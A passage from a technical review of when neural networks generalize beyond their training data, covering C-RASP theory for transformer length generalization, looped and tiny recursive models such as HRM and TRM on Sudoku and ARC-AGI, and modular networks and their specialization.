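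The forecasts nevertheless matched experiments with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, where a language is a set of strings that follow some rule. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that no program exists. However, the researchers chose each model's size and training settings partly by its accuracy on strings of up to 100 symbols, so results on strings longer than those in training had already influenced the setup.

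Finding a C-RASP program by hand takes skill, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, developed an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. It can separate languages that look almost the same. For example, the language whose strings consist of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order has a C-RASP program, but the language with blocks "ab" and "aabb" does not. Transformers generalized much better on the first language.

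They then tested 125 regular languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. On the others, it usually collapsed soon after length 50. Membership in C-RASP predicted the outcome better than any earlier classification. These transformers had no stack, tape or other added structure, so researchers can forecast a network's limits without such additions if they have a theory that fits its architecture.

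As in the Chomsky study, the forecast is about what the architecture can learn. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the settings for each language by accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initializations until five had reached 100% on familiar lengths, and reported the best of these in their main results. A developer who trains one model with one choice of settings can't count on the same outcome.

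### Where the forecast fails

Bounded parity is the clearest problem for C-RASP. A string passes if it has an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 2k. This limit lets a program list every acceptable count, so the task is in C-RASP for every k. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, trained transformers on the task and tested them on strings two to three times as long as any in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect for k = 2 but fell to 93.1% for k = 4, 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64, where guessing would give 50%. The transformers did much better on two other tasks with a similar threshold. Accuracy never fell below 93.8% when they checked for more than k a's, or below 96.8% when they also checked for more a's than b's.

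Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the difference to program size. "More than k" needs a single comparison, and writing k in binary takes about log k digits, whereas bounded parity needs k + 1 comparisons. They proved that the number of training examples sufficient for length generalization is at most exponential in program size. This bound is polynomial in k for the two easy tasks but exponential in k for bounded parity. The explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because bounded parity might need fewer examples than the bound allows. Also, from k = 16 upward the transformers no longer fitted even the training lengths perfectly, so part of the problem was learning the task at those lengths. A forecaster should still consider the shortest program's length as well as whether one exists.

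Forecasts of failure can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues proved that their guarantee does not cover the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on 30-digit addition succeeded with 60 digits. When the training numbers had only 15 digits, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed at 20 digits, so the length of the training examples mattered more than the size of the model.

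A developer would therefore like to calculate how long the training strings need to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no general method can do this, even for programs like the bracket checker, which count positions that are themselves defined by counts. For any system of equations with whole-number unknowns, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its counts of x's, y's and other symbols solve the system. If a solution exists, the program accepts at least one string. Suppose someone could calculate, from a limit on program size, a string length sufficient to tell any two different programs apart. They could then run the equation program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, so the equations would have no solution. This would determine whether any such system has a solution,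 which mathematicians have proved no general method can do.

Given this result, a developer can't calculate a safe training length from the size of the program alone. Some tasks may still not need very long training strings, and many transformers generalized well from length 50.

A limit does exist for more restricted transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. The corresponding programs can compare counts with constants but cannot subtract one count from another, so the bracket checker is not one of them. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that, for these transformers, a training length exponential in program size is always enough and sometimes necessary.

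Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculated the trade-off between the length and the number of training strings in this restricted case. Let s be the number of different symbols, K the maximum training length, N the number of random training strings and C a threshold that depends on the transformer. Their upper limit on the error rate for strings longer than those in training is proportional to 1/(N × a), where a is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is smaller than C, a is zero and there is no guarantee. With two symbols and C = 15, a is about 0.00003 for K = 15 but 0.57 for K = 30, so doubling the maximum length gives the same guarantee with about 19,000 times fewer strings. In their experiments, longer training strings also worked better for the same total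 amount of training text.

The formula is less useful for large models. Henry and colleagues calculate C in two ways. One result grows exponentially with the width of an attention head, and the other with the number of layers and symbols. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so the formula would guarantee generalization only at training lengths far beyond anything practical, even if the model generalizes from much shorter inputs.

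Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that transformers do not avoid these limits just by writing out intermediate steps, even though they can then store results in their own text. Transformers trained from scratch to reason in steps failed on longer versions of parity and two other tasks. One obstacle is that C-RASP cannot express finding the most recent value of a variable in a long text.

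Kraus and colleagues addressed this by having the model record each change to a variable, such as "from 0 to 1", instead of each new value. If a variable starts at 0 and the text contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, its current value must be 1, and the model can work this out by comparing counts. They also gave each storage location its own marker token, so that the model could find it by its label instead of its position. Both changes improved length generalization in the transformers trained from scratch. They also helped when used in prompts for pretrained language models, though how far the limits themselves persist after pretraining is a separate question. However, longer problems need more markers, so the model's vocabulary has to grow with the size of the problem.

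## Recursive networks on longer problems and on puzzles

A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps gets more computation by producing more text. A looped transformer gets it by repeating its layers before it answers, without writing anything down. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used this update rule:

H₀ = 0, and Hₖ = F(Hₖ₋₁ + E) for k = 1, 2, ..., K

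A recursive network passes its state through the same block F, made of one or more transformer layers, K times, using the same weights each time. Hₖ is the state after k passes. Each pass also adds the input E, which has one list of numbers per token, so the original problem stays available. A standard transformer with seven layers has seven different sets of weights and always takes seven steps.

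Reusing layers should suit problems that repeat one step. Suppose five people each hold a ball of a different color and then swap balls in pairs. Every swap works the same way, so a network that has learned to apply one could in principle repeat it as often as necessary. A network that uses each of its seven layers once has to fit twenty swaps into seven steps. If the same two people keep swapping, who holds which ball depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This is the parity task, which no C-RASP program can compute, so a standard transformer should fail on long sequences.

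### How far looping moves the failure boundary

Jung and colleagues trained both kinds of network on problems with 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on longer ones. The looped network made one pass per swap, and the seven-layer network used about the same amount of computation on the training lengths. Both scored 100% on new problems of those lengths. The table shows the percentage of longer problems on which each network placed all five balls correctly, averaged over three seeds.

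| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one small layer | 90.6 | 4.6 | about 0 |
| Standard, seven small layers | 28.1 | 0.0 | about 0 |
| Looped, four larger layers | 99.4 | 35.1 | about 0 |
| Standard, twelve larger layers | 38.1 | 0.0 | about 0 |

Looping let the network solve longer problems before failing, but did not eliminate the failure. Enlarging the looped network extended this range further, while enlarging the standard network helped much less. On problems with 40 to 80 swaps, every network predicted the positions of individual balls about as accurately as guessing.

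The advantage also depended on the form of the input. Each swap had been a single token, and the tokens had no positional encoding, the numbers that usually mark each token's place in a sequence. When the researchers added a standard positional encoding, the small looped network's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also wrote each swap as a short sentence of several tokens, it fell to 0.3%, although the network still solved every problem of the training lengths. Ordinary text is more like these sentences than like the single tokens. A developer who knew only that a network was looped and had learned its training lengths could not have predicted whether its accuracy on slightly longer problems would be near 0% or near 100%.

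Results varied more between seeds beyond the boundary. Three runs of a small looped network with a six-layer block scored 99.0%, 97.7% and 95.8% on 11 to 19 swaps, but 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8% on 20 to 40. Giving every swap the same position label barely changed the average on 20 to 40 swaps, which was 19.9% instead of 19.3%, but cut the standard deviation from 9.4 points to 1.8. These are rough estimates from three runs each, but they suggest a design choice can make a network's accuracy easier to predict without improving it.

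Running a network for longer helped only up to a point. One looped network scored 20.0% on problems with 20 to 40 swaps when it made one pass per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more passes, and 24.4% with three times as many. An operator therefore can't assume that extra passes won't lower accuracy.

### What the loops compute

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal states of two designs to find out why looped transformers fail on long problems. One task was to follow a chain of relations, as in "Ann's manager's neighbor". The networks trained on chains of up to 11 relations and received feedback only on the final answer. To see the intermediate results, the researchers used the network's own output layer to convert internal states into answers. They also copied states from one problem into another to see how the rest of the computation changed.

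The two designs had learned different procedures:

- MR-Loop follows the update rule above, and its number of passes depends on the length of the input. It kept the current person in one place, the token where it gives its answer. On each pass its attention moved to the next relation, which it applied to that person. When the researchers replaced the stored person with one from another problem, the network applied the next relation to the new person.
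- DR-Loop receives the input only once and trains with a number of passes that does not depend on length. It stored each intermediate result at the token of the relation that produced it, so the results spread along the sequence by one or two tokens per pass.

Both procedures continued to work somewhat beyond the training length. The designs also differ in other details, so the experiment doesn't show which feature led to which procedure.

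On much longer chains, the states that carried the computation deteriorated. In one test with MR-Loop, the researchers compared 30-token inputs with the first 20 tokens of the same inputs. On the longer inputs, the network took only 5.5% of the steps from the 12th to the 19th relation correctly, although these relations were the same in both versions. Replacing its stored state with the one from the shorter input raised this to 83.6%. The length of the whole input had damaged steps in the middle of it, so a developer can't assume that the accuracy of each step on short problems will hold on long ones. DR-Loop's average probability for the correct intermediate result fell from 0.98 at the 5th relation to 0.71 at the 16th.

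Neither network had a reliable way to recover from a mistake. MR-Loop overwrites the current person at every step, so after an error it has no correct earlier result to return to. DR-Loop keeps its earlier results, but further passes change them into a form that the next step can't use. Errors therefore persist, and if each step has some chance of going wrong, the chance of an error-free chain falls as the chain gets longer.

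A correct answer to a long problem doesn't show that the network took the intended steps. In another task, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. Suppose M is 50 and the last multiplier is 25. The result is 1 if the current number is even and 26 if it is odd, so the network needs only to track whether that number is even. If M is prime, no such shortcut exists, because multiplying by anything except 0 keeps different numbers different. MR-Loop generalized to longer problems for every composite M tested but for only one of the primes, 11. With M = 50 it gave correct final answers, although the researchers could recover the early intermediate numbers only weakly. Success on a task with shortcuts is therefore poor evidence that a network will succeed on a task without them, even if both tasks repeat one simple step.

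### Networks with more of the procedure built in

The looped transformers had to discover a procedure for themselves. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, instead built most of one into the architecture. Their network evaluates expressions such as "((1 or 0) and (not 0))", where 1 means true and 0 means false. On each pass it does the following:

1. It counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions.
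2. It gathers the symbols inside each of these expressions, keeping the expressions separate.
3. It looks up the value of each expression.
4. It replaces each expression with its value and leaves the rest unchanged.

The example becomes "(1 and 1)" after one pass and "1" after two. The network stops when no brackets are left. The researchers set its weights by hand and proved that it correctly evaluates any fully bracketed expression of this kind, however deeply nested. None of the other looped networks in these experiments has such a guarantee.

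The same architecture, trained from random weights on expressions one and two levels deep, learned the training problems in 10 of 10 runs for arithmetic and in 9 of 10 for true-or-false expressions and for nested list operations such as "the largest of". The networks from the successful runs made no errors on test problems 3 to 30 levels deep, some more than 40,000 tokens long. The proof covers only the hand-set weights, so the evidence for the trained networks comes from these tests and from inspection of their learned weights.

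Standard looped transformers trained on the same problems failed almost as soon as the problems got deeper than those in training. On arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%, they scored 10% to 23% at depth 3 and 0% to 5% at depth 10. On true-or-false expressions, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 12% to 48% at depth 10. These figures include only runs that had learned the training depths, which on arithmetic and list operations meant one run in five. The comparison disadvantages the standard looped transformers because training on two depths gives little evidence of a rule that repeats. The networks in the ball-swapping experiment trained on nine lengths. Still, the comparison shows that bracketed input and repeated layers weren't enough, and that the additional structure was responsible for the better results.

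That structure limits the network to a narrow range of problems. The input must have all its brackets, each operation can have at most three inputs, and the order of the inputs can't matter. Ito and colleagues note that the design doesn't directly support long addition, where each digit may depend on a carry from the one before.

A less restrictive approach addresses the deteriorating states and uncorrected errors that Liang and colleagues found. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to solve sets of equations in which some variables depend on others. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128. Standard transformers that wrote out their steps did well on problems with up to 32 variables and sometimes solved those with about 40, but their accuracy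 fell rapidly beyond that.

The researchers gave a looped transformer feedback during training on the values it should have found after each pass. This helped, but accuracy still declined slowly as problems grew, which they attribute to small numerical errors building up in the state. They therefore made the network convert its state into definite symbols after every pass, such as "the value of this variable is 17", and start the next pass from those symbols. This rounding removes small errors before they accumulate. They also occasionally replaced correct values with wrong ones during training so that the network would learn to repair them. With all these changes, it solved almost every problem at every size tested. The method requires a developer to know a suitable procedure already, have the correct intermediate values for training and choose the symbols in advance.

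### Small recursive models on puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the AI company Sapient released in 2025, applies recursion to puzzles. It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. A fast network updates one part of its state several times, then a slow network updates another part. An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, carrying the state over from one round to the next. The model can produce a complete answer after every round. The designers took the idea of two speeds from the brain.

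*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) as a simplification of HRM in which a single two-layer network does both jobs. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. A 5-million-parameter TRM trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while HRM solved 55.0%.

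Both models became known for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two versions in the table.

| Model | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, public tasks | 2025 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
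| HRM, hidden tasks | 2025 | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, public tasks | 2025 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simpler TRM | 2026 | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The latest scores come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), which also cites 53.8% and 16.0% for a looped transformer with more layers and longer training. These models scored remarkably well for their size, but even in 2025 they did not have the best results. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a system built on the language model Grok-4 that scored 79.6% and 29.4%.

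The two-speed hierarchy contributed little to HRM's scores. ARC Prize, which organizes a competition based on the benchmark, replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow network and enlarged the fast one. The resulting model did about as well as the original and trained in less than half the time.

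The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds during training, when the model receives feedback on its answer after every round (deep supervision). Training with up to 16 rounds raised accuracy by more than 15 points even when the model had only one round at test time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a public copy of TRM. That model scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its fourth, with no further change by the sixth.

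Another large contribution came from extra versions of each puzzle, made by rotating or reflecting the grids or swapping their colors. They gave the models more training data. At test time, TRM also solved 1,000 versions of a puzzle and chose the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that this raised its score from 29.25% to 40.00%.

HRM and TRM have a very clear failure boundary because of how they identify tasks. When they solve a task, they see only the new grid and a code identifying the task, not the task's example pairs. They learn what the code means by training on those pairs. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random code, its accuracy fell from 40% to exactly 0%. Such a model is useless on any task whose code it has not trained on, but an operator can confidently predict this failure and detect it by checking the code. The ARC-AGI scores therefore measure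 how well these models learn a task by training on its examples, and are no evidence that a trained model can handle a new task.

### A puzzle with one empty cell

HRM's other failures are much harder to anticipate. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) took a version of HRM trained on very hard Sudokus and tested it on easy ones with only one row or one cell left blank. HRM often found the answer within a round or two and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept its solution stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. In some cases it never found the solution, even with a single cell to fill. The architecture doesn't force HRM to keep the digits it was given, so it can also overwrite cells that were already correct.

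This behavior contradicts an assumption behind HRM's training. A fixed point of an update is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For example, take a number z and repeatedly replace it with 0.1z + 9. Starting from 0, this gives 9, then 9.9, then 9.99, and the sequence approaches 10. At 10 the update changes nothing, because 0.1 × 10 + 9 = 10. In HRM the number is the model's whole state, and the update is one round of the outer loop. The designers assumed that once HRM has found the correct solution it stays there:

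z* = F(z*, x)

Here x is the puzzle, F is one round and z* is the state that represents the solution.

The assumption lets training use less memory. To adjust the weights, a training program has to calculate how they affected the final state, and tracing this back through every round takes a lot of memory. Near a fixed point, tracing back through only the last step can give a good approximation. In the example, changing the 9 to 10 moves the fixed point from 10 to about 11.11, a change of about 1.11. Applying the new update once, starting from 10, gives 11, a change of 1. The two changes are close because each step multiplies the previous number by only 0.1. With a multiplier of 0.9, the true change would be 10 and the estimate would still be 1. HRM's training relies on this approximation, so it needs a state that has settled and an update that passes on little of any earlier change.

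Jolicoeur-Martineau had already doubted that the state settles. HRM makes four updates and treats the result as a fixed point, rather than repeating the updates until the state stops changing. In the HRM designers' illustration, the state was still changing at that point.

On hard test puzzles the assumption seemed to hold, because HRM kept the solution once it had found it. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave HRM little practice in leaving a nearly complete grid alone. Nearly complete grids were out of distribution, even though they were easier than anything in training.

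Failures on easier inputs are especially damaging to forecasts because people usually assume that a system that can do a difficult task can also do a simpler version of it. Safety testers often rely on this assumption when they concentrate on the hardest cases. An engineer who tested HRM only on hard puzzles and measured accuracy against the number of empty cells would expect accuracy to rise toward 100% as that number fell, but the model would instead become unstable on the easy puzzles. A failure boundary is useful when everything on one side of it is safe, but HRM is unreliable on both sides of its reliable range, and tests at one edge of that range give no information about the other.

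Even among the hard puzzles, difficulty only partly predicted whether HRM would succeed. Exchanging the digits of a Sudoku, so that every 1 becomes a 5 and so on, leaves its logic unchanged, but HRM may solve one version and not another. No measure of logical difficulty could predict these differences, because the versions are equally difficult. Taking a vote over several versions raised HRM's accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%.

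Ren and Liu trace many of the failures on hard puzzles to false fixed points, states in which HRM settles on a wrong answer. In one example, the wrong grid broke fewer Sudoku rules than the grids between it and the solution, so HRM would have had to pass through worse answers to reach the right one. HRM sometimes stayed near such a state for many rounds before jumping to the solution, and sometimes it never left. Its average error over many puzzles fell smoothly, but its error on a single puzzle often stayed level and then dropped suddenly to zero, so the average couldn't be used to predict when, or whether, a particular puzzle would be solved. An operator also can't trust an answer just because the model's state has stopped changing.

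### Repairs and designs trained to settle

Ren and Liu repaired the failure on easy puzzles by adding to the training data a copy of each puzzle with some of the empty cells filled in. HRM then stopped failing on very easy puzzles and stopped changing correct answers, and its accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy on hard puzzles reached 96.9% when they combined this with voting across versions of each puzzle with the digits exchanged and across several checkpoints saved during training. The architecture stayed the same, which supports the view that data can matter more than structure, but someone had to notice the failure before it could be repaired.

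TRM's training calculates the effect of the weights through a full cycle of updates, so it doesn't need the fixed-point assumption. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the old shortcut back, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Replacing the recursion with a search for a true fixed point also slowed training and made the results worse.

Other researchers have since designed models to settle. Some train the model so that its fixed points are solutions, while others constrain the updates so that the state must converge. Glass and colleagues retrained two fixed-point designs on the same 1,000 hard Sudokus used to train TRM and their own Simpler TRM. In Simpler TRM, each update mixes the old state with the new output. Some parts of the state change more slowly than others, and only the slow parts determine the answer. The table gives accuracy on new hard Sudokus.

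| Model | Best point in training, average | End of training, each seed |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler TRM | 92.1% | 90.3%, 92.1% |
| TRM | 88.3% | 70.0%, 84.6% |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 71.1% | 63.5%, 75.5% |
| Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoner | 73.6% | 12.2%, 17.1% |

Training these two models to settle did not make them more accurate than TRM under these conditions. Their designers had reported 94.2% and 96.6%, but one model used about 100 times as much computation per test puzzle and the other trained on five times as many puzzles. Results also varied with the seed. Two runs of TRM peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% but ended training more than 14 points apart on puzzles of a familiar kind. Simpler TRM avoided this late decline, so slowing down part of the state improved both accuracy and consistency between runs, though two runs are too few to measure the spread well.

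Simpler TRM's accuracy also kept improving when it ran for longer than in training, from 91.2% with 16 rounds to 96.7% with 64. The ball-swapping network's accuracy, however, fell when it made too many passes. A developer therefore has to test the effect of extra computation separately for each design and task.

All these Sudoku scores come from hard puzzles like those in training. They measure how often a model reaches a solution, but not whether it would keep the solution to a nearly finished puzzle. HRM's results on hard puzzles didn't reveal its trouble with easy ones, so good scores here can't show that the newer designs are free of that problem.

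### Steps that nobody can read

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a person or another program can check the text for signs that something is going wrong. The text may not accurately reflect the computation, but reading it requires no special tools. A looped model instead takes its steps in hidden states, which are lists of numbers. Ge and colleagues say that written reasoning is easier to interpret but slow and sensitive to errors in single tokens, while reasoning in hidden states is more compact and faster.

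Some hidden steps are easy to decode, because HRM and TRM can output a complete grid after each round. Ren and Liu saw HRM abandon correct solutions by watching these grids change. TRM's working numbers, however, don't correspond to any grid, so the successive grids don't show why its answer changed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes more elaborate methods, such as training small programs to detect particular information in HRM's states and altering the states to see what happens.

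An observer can read a network's hidden state correctly and still wrongly expect its next step to succeed. In DR-Loop, Liang and colleagues examined an intermediate result after several further passes. They could still identify it correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the network could hardly use it any more, and a score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular set of numbers to the state restored the score to 0.698 without changing which result was stored.

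The equation-solving network of Altabaa and colleagues is easier to monitor because it converts its state into symbols after every pass and continues from those symbols alone. Someone who reads the symbols can see everything carried from one pass to the next, but not the computation within each pass. This works because the researchers knew in advance which symbols the problem requires, and nobody has such a list for open-ended tasks.

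## Modular networks and mixtures of experts

A modular network combines its subnetworks, called modules, differently for different inputs. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that has learned to push green boxes and jump over red ones. If it has a module for each action and a module for each color, it should also be able to push red boxes and jump over green ones, even though it has never done either. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization.

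The behavior of such a network should be easier to predict. With 20 actions and 20 colors, there are 400 combinations but only 40 parts. If every part behaves the same way in every combination, a developer can test the 40 parts and predict the rest. This works only if each module has learned a separate function and modules that were never combined in training still work together.

### The same modules in different layouts

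*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty et al., 2018) tested the idea with yes-or-no questions about pictures. Each picture contained five letters or digits, and a question might ask whether there was an A to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) gave 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version of the task, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The training and test pictures were of the same kind, so only the pairings were new.

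If every training question about A also mentions B, a network can fit the data by treating "A and B" as a single unit. It will then have trouble when a question pairs A with C.

The researchers built networks from three modules of the same design. Two modules each received the word for one of the characters, and the other received the word for the relation. In the tree layout, the two character modules each processed the picture and passed their results to the relation module. In the chain layout, only the first module processed the picture directly, and each later module processed the previous module's output. A third layout was a chain with shortcuts that gave all three modules access to the picture. FiLM and MAC, in the table below, are general-purpose networks for answering questions about pictures.

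| Network | Errors on new pairings, hardest version |
|---|---|
| Modules in a tree | close to 0% |
| Modules in a chain | close to 50%, the rate for guessing |
| Modules in a chain with shortcuts | similar to FiLM and MAC |
| MAC | 13.7% ± 10.0 |
| FiLM | 34.7% ± 4.6 |

The chain did the task with little difficulty when its training covered every pairing. It differed from the tree only in how its modules were connected. Dividing a network into modules is therefore not enough, just as computing along a tree was not enough for the tree-structured networks when the trees had the wrong shape.

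The chain's error rate was easy to forecast, but its individual answers were not. Across five training runs, there was little overlap in which questions it answered yes, with an agreement score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). MAC's error rate varied between runs. It was only about 0.5% in 3 of 15 runs, because in those runs the model had learned to attend to the two character words separately. FiLM's error rate was about 30% in every run, so it was less accurate than MAC on average but more consistent.

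How finely a network is divided into modules also affects how well it generalizes. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) compared a network that shared one module across all sub-tasks with one that had a separate module for each sub-task in its middle stage. Both were almost perfect on new questions about pictures with five characters. When the pictures had only two characters, so training showed fewer characters together, the network with separate modules did significantly better.

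### Leaving the layout to training

The tree layout works because its designers knew how the task divides. For most real tasks nobody knows this, so Bahdanau and colleagues tried to let training find the layout. Their network computed one answer with the tree and another with the chain, then averaged the two, weighting each by the probability assigned to its layout. Training could adjust these probabilities. They tried two types of module. In one, the question word determined all the module's main weights, and in the other it only rescaled the results of weights shared by all words. The table shows average errors on the hardest version over five runs.

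| Starting probability of the tree | Word determines the weights | Word rescales shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Networks that started with a 10% probability of the tree layout kept the chain layout and failed. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 10% a lucky start, because harder tasks have far more than two possible layouts.

They also fixed the tree layout but let training decide which words each module received. On the hardest version, these networks had an average error rate of 27.2%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. When each character had two partners in training instead of one, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth had 26% errors, so the average of 2.8% was not representative of any run. With 18 partners per character, all ten runs succeeded. More varied data made up for the missing design knowledge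 and made the outcome easier to predict.

The newer *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a transformer, FiLM and two modular networks. All four performed about equally well once each character had at least eight partners in training. With fewer partners, a modular network called SyncNet did best, scoring 72.9% with one partner, 81.1% with two and 96.3% with four, each 4 to 6 points above the next-best network. These gains are useful, but 72.9% is far below the hand-designed tree's score, though the training conditions differed. Every network was nearly perfect on familiar pairings, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them.

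### Modules that do not specialize

Many modular networks have to learn for themselves how to divide the work. To find out how well they do it, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Each input came with a code that identified the rule to apply. In the simplest tasks, every rule added two numbers in different proportions. The number of modules always equaled the number of rules, so an ideal network would use one module for each rule. They compared four designs:

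- A single undivided network received the numbers and the code.
- A modular network computed an answer and a confidence score in each module, then averaged the answers according to the scores.
- Another modular network computed the scores from the code alone, so that the numbers could not distract it.
- In the last design, the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The network with assigned modules usually did best, both on familiar inputs and on OOD inputs (more widely spread numbers or sequences of a different length). Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The modular network that had to learn the whole division did only slightly better than the undivided network. With few rules, undivided networks often did as well or better.

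The learned divisions were poor partly because of collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing while others handle several rules. One of the measures that Mittal and colleagues used for it is

collapse = 1 − R × p

Here R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least-used one. With four modules, the collapse is 0 if they share the work equally (p = 1/4) and 1 if one of them is never active (p = 0). Collapse and poor specialization both became worse as the number of rules grew, even though these networks could represent a perfect division. A developer could not infer from a diagram showing 32 modules that they computed 32 separate functions. If they did not, testing the modules one at a time would be a poor way to predict what they do together.

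*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* draws the same distinction. The design guarantees that the network composes its modules, but not that the modules specialize. Standard networks also form something like modules during training. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) searched for groups of weights that perform a particular function. A compositional solution would use different groups for different functions and reuse a group whenever its function is needed again. The groups in typical networks did not tend to support such solutions.

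Designers can force modules to specialize by restricting what each one receives. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that learned functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

One example is a bell-shaped hill whose height depends on the sum of two squares. In the modular network, one module received only x₁ and the other only x₂. Each learned a quadratic curve that was correct except for a shift and a change of scale, and the network remained accurate far from its training inputs. A fully connected network with the same number of units matched it on familiar inputs but did much worse elsewhere. Neither module could compute the other's part, because it never received the other's input. This solution again relied on the designers' knowledge that the two inputs contributed separately.

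### Which combinations training has to cover

Modules may each learn a correct function and still be incompatible with one another. Schug and colleagues studied this with a "teacher" network that has several sets of weights, its modules. For each task, the teacher uses a weighted sum of some of these modules as its first layer. A "student" network of the same design must recover the modules from the teacher's inputs and outputs.

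Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has been trained on every module, but it may still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep all their connections, the output stays the same. The student may therefore learn modules 1 to 3 with the neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the neurons in another. It can still do every training task correctly, because none of them mixes the two groups. But when the student adds module 1 to module 6, it adds the weights of neurons that do different jobs. Including one more kind of training task, which combines 3 with 4, fixes this by forcing all six modules into the same order.

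Schug and colleagues proved that, apart from some technical assumptions, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination if three conditions hold:

- Each module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks link all the modules, either directly or through other modules.
- The student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher and no more. With a spare module for every training task, it could memorize the tasks separately.

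The number of training tasks this takes grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the perfect fit. In experiments, modular students handled new combinations well, while two undivided designs failed. But when the training tasks left out one of the modules, the modular students did worse than the undivided ones on tasks that required it. They also lost accuracy when a task combined more modules than any training task had.

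### Ordinary networks with enough data

Later work from some of the same researchers shows that a network doesn't need modules to combine familiar parts, although these results suggest that it does. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain fully connected networks on tasks of the same type. When the tasks were built from 16 modules, with up to three in each task, the networks' R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The networks succeeded whether the researchers described the task with a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples, although some descriptions required a larger network.

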